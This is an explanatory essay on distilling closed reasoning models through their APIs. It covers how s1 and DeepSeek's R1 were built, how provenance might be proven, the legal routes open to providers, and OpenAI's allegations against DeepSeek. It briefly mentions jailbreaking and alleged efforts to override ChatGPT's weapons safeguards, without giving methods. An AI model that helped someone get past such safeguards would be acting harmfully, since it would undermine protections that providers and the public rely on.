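# Distillation of closed reasoning models through API outputs, and the problem of proving where a model came from

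## What distillation through an API is

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers first used it to compress their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and they still do. But a developer can also distil another company's model by buying access like any other customer, sending in questions, and training on the answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google say that Chinese laboratories have done this to their models on a large scale. DeepSeek, the best known of those laboratories, disputes the charge about its R1 model. Whether outsiders can settle such a dispute depends on what traces of the teacher remain in the student.

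### Tokens, traces and two kinds of training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. Software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers' programs send prompts and receive text through an API (application programming interface). Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model.

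A reasoning model writes out its working, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. Traces can be long, and *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports an average of 8,793 tokens per problem on mathematics competitions from 2024. A trace includes dead ends and checks, which make it far more useful than a bare answer for training a student model. Most providers of closed models now show customers only a summary of the trace.

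In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a developer further trains an already working model to reproduce example responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own attempts, a scorer rates them, and training makes the better ones more likely. For mathematics, the scorer can be a simple program that compares the final answer with the known correct answer.

### From prompts to a student

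To distill a teacher model T, a developer sends it a list of prompts x₁ to x_N, records each response yᵢ = T(xᵢ), and fine-tunes a base student model S₀ on the pairs to produce the distilled student S. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition. Most of the work is in choosing the prompts and discarding responses.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) documented every step of a small example in *s1*. They gathered 59,029 questions from 16 sources, over half of them from one collection of mathematics problems. They sent each question to Google's Gemini Flash Thinking API, which at that time returned the trace along with the answer. Removing examples with API errors or formatting faults left 51,581. To remove easy questions, they had two of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models try them all and dropped any that either model solved,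 which left 24,496. They then selected 1,000 across subjects, favouring long traces. Fine-tuning a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on those 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

The team kept wrong answers in the dataset because they wanted the student to learn the reasoning process, and their grader marked only 53.6% of the solutions correct. The dataset of 1,000 examples took about 59,000 API requests to build, so the number of requests can be far larger than the finished dataset suggests.

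Many developers follow distillation with RL. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on the same questions by distillation, by RL, and by distillation followed by RL. The combination worked best. They attribute this to distillation widening the range of problems the student can solve given many attempts, and RL then making the successful attempts more likely. They had the resources to test the combination only on models of up to 3 billion weights, so its value for frontier models is an extrapolation, though a fairly safe one, since DeepSeek's recipe for R1 alternates SFT and RL. Later RL complicates the search for signs of a teacher, because the student's last training may not have been on the teacher's text.

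### Learning from text alone

During fine-tuning, the training procedure adjusts the student's weights to lower this quantity, the loss:

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y_<t)

Here yₜ is the t-th token of the teacher's response, y_<t is everything before it, and p is the probability that the student currently gives to that token. A probability of one half adds 0.69 to the loss, and a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6. The loss is therefore largest where the teacher wrote something the student would hardly ever have written. Nothing in the formula identifies the text as a teacher's. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016), which proposed this method for machine translation, points out that the final step is identical to ordinary training with a new dataset.

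An earlier method passes on much more. Hinton and colleagues (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained the student to match all of the teacher's probabilities, which they called soft targets. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". A teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 6%, and spread the rest thinly over thousands of other tokens. The written text holds only "Canberra", while the probabilities also show that Sydney is a much better wrong answer than Tuesday. For a language model the loss becomes

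L_soft = −Σₜ Σᵥ q(v | x, y_<t) log p(v | x, y_<t)

where q is the teacher's probability for token v and the inner sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Hinton and colleagues also flattened the probabilities with a setting called temperature, so that the small ones counted for more. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation in machine translation, uses the names soft distillation for matching probabilities and hard distillation for training on text.

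Closed APIs rarely return token probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this as the practical reason for distilling from text. A user in the developer-forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* showed that OpenAI's API does return the 20 most likely tokens at each position for GPT-4.1 nano, an older model that does not reason before answering. For the GPT-5 series, a user in another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, said to expect the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models".

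A student model can still learn a lot from a teacher's text without seeing its probabilities. *SODA* (2026) describes a different weakness of plain imitation, which is that the student never trains on its own mistakes. To address this, SODA collects the student's answers once, before training, and contrasts them with the teacher's. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) scores the student's own answers against a rubric during training. In one comparison, a student with 4 billion weights learned from a larger Qwen model. Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's text raised the student's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, from 24.2% to 26.7%. The rubric method, which also used only text from the teacher, raised it to 63.3%.

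### Teachers that grade and rewrite

A teacher model can write examples for a student to imitate, or it can judge the student's attempts. Developers also use models to rewrite or clean text from other sources. DeepSeek used models in all three ways to make R1, and every model that *DeepSeek-R1* names in these roles was DeepSeek's own. An early version of R1 wrote reasoning traces. An older model, DeepSeek-V3, compared some of the answers with reference solutions to determine which ones stayed in the dataset. V3 also translated the reasoning in mixed-language traces into the language of the question.

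The roles often fall to models from different companies. In the s1 project, the text came from Gemini, but Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the Qwen models' attempts and sorted the questions by subject. Claude therefore helped select the student's training data but wrote none of the reasoning in it. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) found that a single Qwen model filled two roles in training Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. It wrote responses for preference training (where a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers) and served as the judge in RL.

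Adhikesaven and colleagues argue that such uses, among which they list filtering, rewriting, judging and generating training text, leave "little or no trace in model parameters". This seems right for filtering and judging, because a grade carries very little information and a filter only removes data. I am less convinced when the student imitated the text token by token, because millions of the teacher's word choices went directly into the loss.

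### How much text is enough

The s1 result surprised people because 1,000 examples is so few. DeepSeek used far more, fine-tuning six students on about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning examples. The students were built on Qwen and Llama models (Llama is Meta's open-weight family). For each reasoning prompt, DeepSeek sampled several responses and kept only correct ones. The averages given in *DeepSeek-R1* imply a total of about 4.3 billion tokens. The scores below, in per cent, date from early 2025 and newer models have long since passed them, but they show how well the students performed after training on each amount of text. MATH-500 is a set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond consists of 198 science questions at doctoral level.

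| Model (32 billion weights) | Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | starting point for s1 | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | SFT on 1,000 Gemini responses | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SFT on about 800,000 DeepSeek responses | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | RL only, over 10,000 steps | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |

Adding the word "Wait" during inference whenever s1 was about to stop reasoning raised its AIME score to 56.7%, compared with 60% for its teacher.

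AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points and small gaps mean little. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained on all 59,000 examples, the model scored 53.3%, one problem better than with the chosen 1,000, but training took more than fifty times the computing time. A random 1,000 gave 36.7%, so at this scale the choice of examples clearly mattered more than their number. The gap between s1 and DeepSeek's student is harder to interpret, because the teacher differed as well as the number of examples. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 examples could ever match the larger set.

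The s1 paper's guess is that so little text has such a large effect because the student had already seen a great deal of reasoning in its original training, and fine-tuning merely activates an ability it already has. Nobody trained a comparable model without that earlier exposure to see whether the effect would vanish, so *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which covers the same s1 work, goes too far in presenting this explanation as something the result reveals. If the guess is right, a teacher's contribution can be decisive for performance and still be a tiny share of the student's training text.

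The last row of the table shows one reason a developer might distil. DeepSeek ran RL directly on the 32-billion-weight Qwen base model, and the result scored 25.6 points lower on AIME than the distilled version. Javaheri and colleagues found that RL did better than distillation in nearly all their comparisons. The results may differ because their teacher models had at most 14 billion weights, while DeepSeek's had 671 billion.

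Distillation is disputed when the teacher model's owner forbids it, but it is not improper in itself. Rawat and colleagues call it a standard way to transfer capabilities. DeepSeek distilled its own model and published the student models, and it released R1 under the MIT License, which permits almost any use. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) records that the s1 team later replaced the Gemini traces with traces from R1.

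### Descent by weights and descent by data

DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by taking the weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and training them further on text from DeepSeek's own models. The model therefore descends from Qwen by weights and from DeepSeek's models by data. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two relationships in its catalogue of 13 ways in which one model or dataset can feed into another.

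An investigator who has the weights of both models can usually recognize a fine-tuned copy by comparing them, because fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually changes them only a little. This comparison doesn't work for a model distilled through an API. The teacher's weights never left its owner's servers, and the student's weights started from a different model, often one of a different size and design. Only text passed between the two, and the student's developer may have kept or deleted it, since the finished model works without it.

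Developers can also train a model on another model's outputs without knowing it. Hong and colleagues found in Anthropic's report on Claude 4 that an early version had accidentally been trained on false statements written by Claude 3 and then repeated them. Sometimes the outputs arrive through an intermediate dataset. Adhikesaven and colleagues traced the fine-tuning data of DR Tulu, an open model, through another project, ScholarQA, back to Claude Sonnet 3.7. The developers concerned had not known about several of the links that the team recovered.

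The provenance problem arises when someone has a model and suspects that its lineage, the set of earlier models from which it descends by weights or by data, includes a closed model whose owner never agreed. Distillation detection is deciding whether the model learned from any candidate teacher at all. Attribution, which means naming the teacher among several candidates, is easier because it assumes that one of them was the teacher. The investigator usually does not know which prompts were used, how the outputs were filtered or what training came afterwards. Similarity alone is weak evidence, since two models can resemble each other because one learned from the other, because both were trained on the same web pages, or because both learned from a third model. The answer matters to the owner of the teacher, and also to regulators whose rules depend on how much computation went into training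 a model, because a distilled student can reach a given ability with far less computation.

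## What the terms of service forbid, and whether the ban binds

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each forbid customers to use what they buy to build competing models. The ban is in their terms of service, the standard contracts customers accept when they open an account. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover individuals, and a separate Services Agreement covers businesses and API customers. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover its API, and other terms cover consumers. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* cover developers who use Gemini. For Anthropic's consumer terms, the table follows the wording quoted in *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude* (Jenkins, 2026), on the intellectual-property blog IPKat.

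| Terms | Date | Forbidden use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals | January 1, 2026 | "Use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI" |
| OpenAI, businesses and API | May 2025 version | "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services" |
| Anthropic, API | June 17, 2025 | Access "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" |
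| Anthropic, consumers | As of March 2026 | Developing competing products, including "to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models" |
| Google, Gemini API | 2025 version | Using the services "to develop models that compete with the Services" |

The date for Anthropic's API terms comes from ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms. OpenAI has since reissued its business agreement, and ConductAtlas dates the new version January 1, 2026. Google's ban on developing competing models also appears in ConductAtlas's 2026 summary of the Gemini terms.

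OpenAI and Anthropic do not define "compete". A university group that trains a small mathematics model on Gemini's answers, as the s1 team did, could argue that it competes with nobody. OpenAI's business agreement also exempts models that sort or classify data, provided the customer keeps them in-house. The word "any" in Anthropic's consumer terms can be read as extending the ban to every model, or the phrase can be read as only giving examples of competing products. Google's earlier terms, the *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023), were clearly broader and barred customers from using the services to develop any machine-learning models.

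OpenAI restricts what customers do with outputs, while Anthropic restricts the purpose for which they access the service. Suppose a company collects Claude's answers during ordinary work and decides a year later to train a rival model on them. It could argue that it never accessed Claude "to build" a competitor. That argument fails under OpenAI's wording, because only the use of the output matters. OpenAI's wording also seems to cover a developer that uses GPT models only to grade a student model's attempts, since a grade is an output too. Grading leaves little or no trace in the student, so nobody could detect this use by examining the finished model.

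DeepSeek took the opposite course with R1. Under its MIT License anyone may train a rival on R1's reasoning traces, including DeepSeek's direct competitors.

### Breach of contract

Breaking one of these clauses is not automatically theft, or unlawful in any wider sense. According to *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (2026), the legal stakes depend on how the developer gained access to the teacher and on the contractual or statutory limits on that access. The newsletter post *Distilling the arguments down* observes that the AI companies have mostly relied on contract law rather than intellectual property law.

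A provider suing for breach of contract has to show that the defendant accepted the terms and broke them, and that the provider lost money as a result. Acceptance is hard to prove here. Anthropic says in its February 2026 statement, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, that it offers no commercial access to Claude in China and that laboratories there use proxy services, which resell access from networks of fraudulent accounts. The account holder who accepted the terms may therefore be a reseller or an invented person. Anthropic would have to link the account to a laboratory before it could enforce the terms against that laboratory.

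Even a provider that proved all this might recover little. Anthropic's commercial terms exclude lost profits, which are the main harm when a cheaper imitation takes a company's customers, and cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A customer that spent $500,000 on queries in that period and used the answers to build a successful rival would owe at most $500,000. The limits apply only as far as the law permits, so Anthropic could argue that they should not apply to deliberate fraud. OpenAI protected itself better in the May 2025 version of its business agreement, which lifts the cap for wilful misconduct and allows claims for lost profits when a customer breaks the use restrictions.

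US copyright law may also weaken the ban, because it can override a state-law contract claim that merely duplicates copyright protection. Courts disagree about which contract claims it overrides. Jenkins thinks it debatable whether the clauses in Anthropic's consumer terms are unfair under the EU directive on unfair contract terms. Even if they are, this would be of little use to a rival laboratory, because the directive protects only consumers.

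Suspending a customer is much easier than suing one. Anthropic may suspend a customer when it "reasonably believes" that the customer has broken the use restrictions, and it doesn't have to prove that training took place.

### Copyright

For a copyright claim, a provider must own a copyright in the text and show that the defendant copied protected expression. The claim probably fails on ownership, because US copyright requires a human author. In January 2025, the US Copyright Office analysed how much a person must contribute before AI output qualifies, and concluded that existing law was adequate (Law Journal Newsletters, 2025). The law firm Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection* notes that the Office's view does not bind courts in infringement cases, but a reasoning trace that a model wrote in reply to an automated prompt involves almost no human authorship.

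The providers also assign to users any rights they might have in the output. OpenAI assigns all its "right, title, and interest, if any." Anthropic does the same for API customers, but only if they comply with its terms. It could therefore argue that a customer who broke the terms never received the rights, although it disclaims any rights in the outputs in the preceding sentence of those terms. The argument would matter only if Anthropic had a copyright in the outputs to begin with.

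A provider could claim instead that the student model is itself an unauthorised copy of the teacher, or a work derived from it. Fenwick expects this claim to face significant legal challenges. The student's developer never had the teacher's weights or source code, and Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* compares the process to a student who takes notes at a professor's public lectures and builds a shorter course from them. The comparison is a little generous, because during fine-tuning the student model learns to reproduce the teacher's text token by token. Still, copyright protects particular expression, not methods or the abilities a distiller wants. In *From Prompt to Clone*, Philipp (2026) examined model architecture, training data, imitation of behaviour and fair use (the US doctrine that permits some copying without permission). She concluded that distillation is unlikely to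 infringe copyright under existing US law, though she thinks the law needs rethinking.

Patents are not much help either. According to Jenkins, a provider would probably have to prove that its patent claims cover the student model's internal design, and similar behaviour would not be enough.

### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The provider must also show that the defendant obtained it improperly. Weights and training methods qualify, but a distiller takes only answers, which anyone with an account can get. Jenkins calls it "a bit of a stretch" to treat outputs as secret when thousands of users can see them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts also class outputs as the customer's confidential information, which makes it harder for either company to claim them as its own secrets.

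The providers' best argument concerns quantity. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) discusses *Compulife Software v. Newman*, in which a federal appeals court let a claim proceed over the mass scraping of life-insurance quotes. Anyone could look up a quote online, but the defendant had allegedly gathered enough of the underlying database to threaten the plaintiff's business. An AI company might argue the same about millions of exchanges collected through coordinated accounts. Sokhansanj thinks the case doesn't extend to distillation, since it also involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied code. That seems right, because the insurance quotes came from a database that existed before anyone scraped it, while a model composes each answer on request.

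Sokhansanj accepts that a distiller who obtained full nonpublic reasoning traces or token probabilities would be in a different position, but wrote in July 2026 that there was no evidence that this had happened. In September, Anthropic alleged that one campaign had targeted Claude's chain-of-thought reasoning, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). That allegation doesn't show that the campaign obtained hidden traces, since a model asked to explain its steps will write an explanation in its ordinary answer, where every customer can read it.

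Reverse engineering also complicates trade-secret claims. US federal law does not count it as an improper means of learning a secret, and the EU's trade-secrets directive allows some reverse engineering of lawfully acquired products unless a contract restricts it. OpenAI's terms do restrict it, and they define it to include "model extraction or stealing attacks." In Europe, then, a trade-secret claim may depend on the same contract that the provider would have trouble enforcing directly. Sokhansanj knows of one recent lawsuit in which the plaintiff claimed trade-secret theft through jailbreaking (prompting a model to ignore its restrictions), but it settled before the court reached the merits.

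### Computer-misuse law

A company that sues under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US statute against hacking, must show that the defendant accessed a computer without authorisation or went beyond the access it had, and usually that this caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court read the statute narrowly. As Sokhansanj explains, liability depends on whether a person entered a part of the system that was closed to them, and a bad purpose does not make permitted access a crime. A paying customer who trains a rival model in breach of the terms has therefore probably not violated the Act.

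The legal position changes once the provider has banned the customer. Sokhansanj suggests that someone who gets back in with false accounts or misrepresented credentials may well fall under the Act. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of defendants who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to extract protected records. A new account in an invented name is a weaker case, because the provider issued the login. Stolen API keys are much closer to *Cuomo*, and ClawBeat's summary of the September allegations includes illegally obtained keys.

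This looks like the most promising of the four routes for a provider, at least where the facts include bans and false identities. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which favours sanctions, also says this route may fit more directly than trade-secret charges, but warns that indictments of people in China would be hard to enforce. *License to Distill*, from the investment firm Variant, likewise predicts that the fight will be about how the distiller gained access, because the claims over training itself are relatively weak. A provider that took this route could win without proving what happened to the text afterwards, including whether another model learned from it.

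### Text that passes through other hands

A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so if a customer saves a million answers and sells them, a buyer who never accepted the terms isn't bound by them. Hartford, in *Demystifying OpenAI’s Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses*, argues that because OpenAI gives users ownership of their outputs, users can publish them under an open licence, and others can then train competing models on them without being bound by OpenAI's restrictions. He is a developer rather than a lawyer, but he seems to be right on the main point. The terms don't attach to the text itself, and without a copyright the provider has nothing it can enforce against people who never agreed to them.

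Anthropic forbids customers to support anyone else's attempt to build a competing product, so a customer who knowingly sells transcripts to a rival breaks the terms even without training a model. A buyer who persuaded the customer to do this could also face a claim for interfering with a contract. The provider would have to prove that the buyer knew of the restriction and meant to cause the breach, which is difficult if the transcripts were already on sale.

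Sales of user transcripts may already be common. According to ClawBeat, Anthropic alleged in September that laboratories were buying them from resellers. Other developers obtain the text innocently, as in some of the links that Adhikesaven and colleagues recovered.

### The fairness objection

The providers trained their models on other people's writing, much of it without permission. In covering Anthropic's complaint about distillation, Fortune (2026) also noted that the company had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who had accused it of downloading books in bulk from pirate libraries. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, called it "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale".

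Anthropic answered, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), that distillation is legitimate when developers follow the rules for licensed, open-source technology. Just Security, in a fuller defence, concedes that US laboratories often scraped websites in ways that may have broken their terms of service. But it argues that the Chinese laboratories used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get past access restrictions, while authors can sue American companies in US courts. It adds that the US government has a national-security interest in the matter whatever the companies did.

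This is a good reply about fraud, since one company's misconduct doesn't excuse another's. It is much less convincing about simply training on text that someone else produced, because the providers did that too. If they ignored other people's terms of service, they can hardly use their own to distinguish the two cases. A provider that asked a court to treat training on its outputs as copyright infringement would also give an argument to every author who is suing it. Sokhansanj treats the providers' debt to what he calls "the commons of human knowledge" as a reason not to grant them new rights over outputs, and this is the strongest form of the objection.

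### Admissions and lawsuits

American developers also distil each other's models. Musk, testifying in 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to at least some extent. Sokhansanj also quotes him as saying that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". Musk's admission about xAI is strong evidence, because he made it under oath about his own company and had little to gain from it. His claim about other companies deserves more caution, since it makes xAI's conduct look ordinary.

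A search up to December 2026 found no lawsuit by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google against a company for distilling their models, and no court ruling on whether the practice is lawful. Everything written about the four routes is therefore still prediction. Some legal action may have gone unseen, because Anthropic and OpenAI send most contract disputes to arbitration, which is usually private. Either company may still ask a court to order a customer to stop.

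### What a contract is evidence of

The terms in force on a given day show whether a customer was allowed to train a competing model on the outputs, but not whether anyone did. Anthropic can ask customers to verify their identity and their use of the service, but its terms don't expressly give it the right to inspect their training data. A court could order a defendant to produce its training records, which would be better evidence than any test on the finished model.

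A ban also doesn't prove that a company hasn't distilled a rival's model. Rawat and colleagues needed models for their controlled experiments that had not already learned from one another. They mostly chose families from different US organisations, reasoning that legal constraints limit distillation between companies. Musk's testimony shows that at least one American company, xAI, trained on a rival's outputs anyway. This doesn't directly undermine the experiments, which used no xAI models.

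## OpenAI's allegations against DeepSeek and DeepSeek's answer

DeepSeek, a company based in Hangzhou, released R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek reported that the model solved 79.8% of the problems on AIME 2024. OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, had appeared only four months earlier and solved 79.2%. American share prices plunged, and people began asking how a little-known laboratory had caught up so quickly.

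Within days OpenAI said it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had improperly distilled its models. It told Fortune (2025) that it had worked with its partner Microsoft to identify distillation attempts and had closed the accounts responsible, but it declined to describe its evidence about DeepSeek. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people who might be linked to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in autumn 2024. According to a later Bloomberg account in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI and Microsoft opened an investigation into whether DeepSeek had obtained data without authorisation. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said on Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

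DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and built R1 on the same base model, so outputs collected that autumn could have been in the training data for either model. But nobody published the account records, and Bloomberg's sources were not sure that the people who collected the outputs worked for DeepSeek.

### The letter of February 2026

In a letter to the House Select Committee on China on February 12, 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories. Yusuf Mahmood, who cited the letter in written testimony to the committee that April, gives its subject as "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI".

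OpenAI wrote that it had "observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees" getting round its access restrictions, according to a Reuters report in The News. It said the accounts reached its models through third-party routers, services that pass on requests and so hide where they come from. OpenAI also wrote that DeepSeek employees had developed code to "obtain outputs for distillation in programmatic ways", as quoted by Just Security.

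OpenAI runs the servers, so it can see which accounts send requests, how many they send and through which intermediary. It has to infer who owns an account. According to the Taipei Times, an internal review suggested the link to DeepSeek employees, but the quoted passages don't explain how OpenAI made that link. Every API customer writes code to obtain outputs, so unless OpenAI also has DeepSeek's code or messages, the words "for distillation" are its interpretation of the traffic. Any training would have happened on DeepSeek's computers, which OpenAI can't observe.

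The letter also deals mostly with conduct after R1 was trained. OpenAI described "new, obfuscated methods", and Bloomberg understood the complaint to be about training the successor to R1, which was a year old by then. If DeepSeek's staff were collecting outputs in 2025, that would make it more believable that they did so in 2024, but it wouldn't prove it.

Others have made stronger claims than OpenAI did. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, reported in *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) that DeepSeek relied on unauthorised resellers. In Bloomberg's account, OpenAI pointed to networks of such resellers but did not say that DeepSeek used them. The think tank also mentioned possible efforts to override ChatGPT's safeguards on chemical and biological weapons, whereas Bloomberg reported OpenAI's warning that safeguards tend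 to be lost when someone copies a model's capabilities. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the committee, said that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek".

Mahmood told the committee that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack to create R1, and added that DeepSeek's paper describes how it used "external data" to improve the model. In the paper, DeepSeek describes examples from its own models and web pages that happened to contain OpenAI text, neither of which amounts to admitting an attack.

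### DeepSeek's denial and its concession

DeepSeek had responded to the allegations five months before the letter. On September 17, 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, along with the company's exchanges with the referees. Elizabeth Gibney described the exchanges in an article for *Nature*, which Scientific American reprinted as *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that its base model had trained on the web and so had taken in whatever AI-written text was already there.

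DeepSeek gives its fullest answer in the supplement to its *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). It says it trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that could predict text but had not yet been trained to answer questions as an assistant, on "plain web pages and e-books, without incorporating any synthetic data". It concedes that some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", and that the base model may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. It also says that it did not intentionally include OpenAI's synthetic data in the cooldown, the final phase of this training, and that all the data in that phase came from crawling the web.

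These statements leave some gaps. A web page full of ChatGPT answers counts as naturally occurring text under DeepSeek's description, even if someone generated the answers in bulk. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes another statement, in which DeepSeek says it also obtains licensed datasets from outside providers. This is hard to reconcile with training only on web pages and e-books, unless the licensed data went into other models or other stages. A data vendor could also have used ChatGPT to write its datasets without DeepSeek knowing.

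DeepSeek denies that R1 copied OpenAI's reasoning examples, while OpenAI says that DeepSeek's employees evaded its controls to collect its outputs. Both claims could be true, for instance if the employees used the outputs to test their own models or to train something other than R1. DeepSeek did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the letter.

Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Gibney that the rebuttal was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". That is fairly modest praise, since DeepSeek didn't publish its training data and readers could judge only whether the description was plausible. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, whose author published a critique of the study in another journal, faults the study for disclosing its training data opaquely and for being difficult to reproduce.

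### R1-Zero, a model trained without example traces

DeepSeek's best evidence is a second model, R1-Zero. The company trained it by applying RL directly to V3-Base, without first fine-tuning on anyone's reasoning traces. DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The model made 16 attempts at each question. A program rewarded each attempt for a correct final answer and for following the format, but did not evaluate the reasoning.

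The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others on the same question. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₁₆)) / std(r₁, …, r₁₆)

Suppose all 16 attempts keep to the format and four reach the right answer. The rewards for correctness have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely, using only text the model itself wrote.

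DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers. The responses grew much longer during training, and the model began to check its own work and try other approaches. At one point it began using the word "wait" far more often. No step of this training required reasoning traces from a teacher model.

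R1 scored only 1.9 points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, which is less than one problem, so whatever DeepSeek added after R1-Zero can't account for much of R1's ability at contest mathematics. The later stages mattered more for programming. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of coding problems, R1-Zero solved 58.8% of the medium problems and 17.1% of the hard ones, while R1 solved 83.5% and 34.4%. An outside teacher could have contributed more to that improvement, although the later stages also included a great deal of further RL.

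### Where outside text could have entered R1

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore went back to V3-Base and built R1 in several stages, starting with a few thousand examples it called cold-start data. R1 was trained on data derived from R1-Zero but did not start from its weights.

To make these examples, DeepSeek had R1-Zero attempt thousands of problems and kept the attempts with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some traces in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek-V3 tidied the reasoning and wrote out readable solutions, since R1-Zero tended to give only the final answer. DeepSeek says it made the examples mainly to please users, who prefer reasoning in the first person. R1 writes "I" more often than R1-Zero, which tended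 to write "we" or avoid the first person.

| Stage | Source of the text or rewards, according to DeepSeek | Possible way in for outside outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Training of V3-Base | 14.8 trillion tokens, from web pages and e-books | Web pages with OpenAI answers, which DeepSeek concedes |
| Cold start | Thousands of R1-Zero traces, rewritten by people and models | The model that did the rewriting |
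| First RL stage | R1's own attempts, with automatic scoring | The reference answers |
| Fine-tuning | About 600,000 reasoning examples from R1's first RL stage, and about 200,000 others, partly from V3's fine-tuning data | Older text in the V3 data |
| Second RL stage | R1's own attempts, some scored by models trained on preference and safety data | The judgments behind those scores |

The cold start is the stage where DeepSeek's account leaves the most room for the use of another company's model. At one point the supplement identifies the model that did the rewriting only as "an LLM", although it names DeepSeek-V3 for the later tidying. The first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, from January 2025, listed prompting models directly for detailed answers among several ways of collecting the examples, but did not specify whose models. If one of OpenAI's models did some of the rewriting, R1 could have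 picked up its phrasing while the reasoning steps still came from R1-Zero. There is no public evidence that this happened.

An outside model could also have influenced R1 in the second RL stage without writing any of R1's training text. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness scorer on 66,000 pairs of answers and says that V3 judged each pair four times, but an outside model could have done the judging. Anthropic later alleged that DeepSeek used Claude in roughly this way.

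### What there was to copy from o1

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces from customers and showed at most a summary, so DeepSeek could not simply have paid for API access and collected the traces, as the s1 team did with Gemini's.

DeepSeek could have bought step-by-step answers from GPT-4o, which showed its working, but those answers are very different from R1's traces. On a set of mathematics contests from 2024, GPT-4o wrote an average of 711 tokens per problem and solved 24.7% of the problems, while R1 wrote about twelve times as many tokens and solved 61.8%. Imitating GPT-4o would not have taught a model to reason for thousands of tokens and correct itself along the way, though many competent short solutions might well have made the base model better at mathematics.

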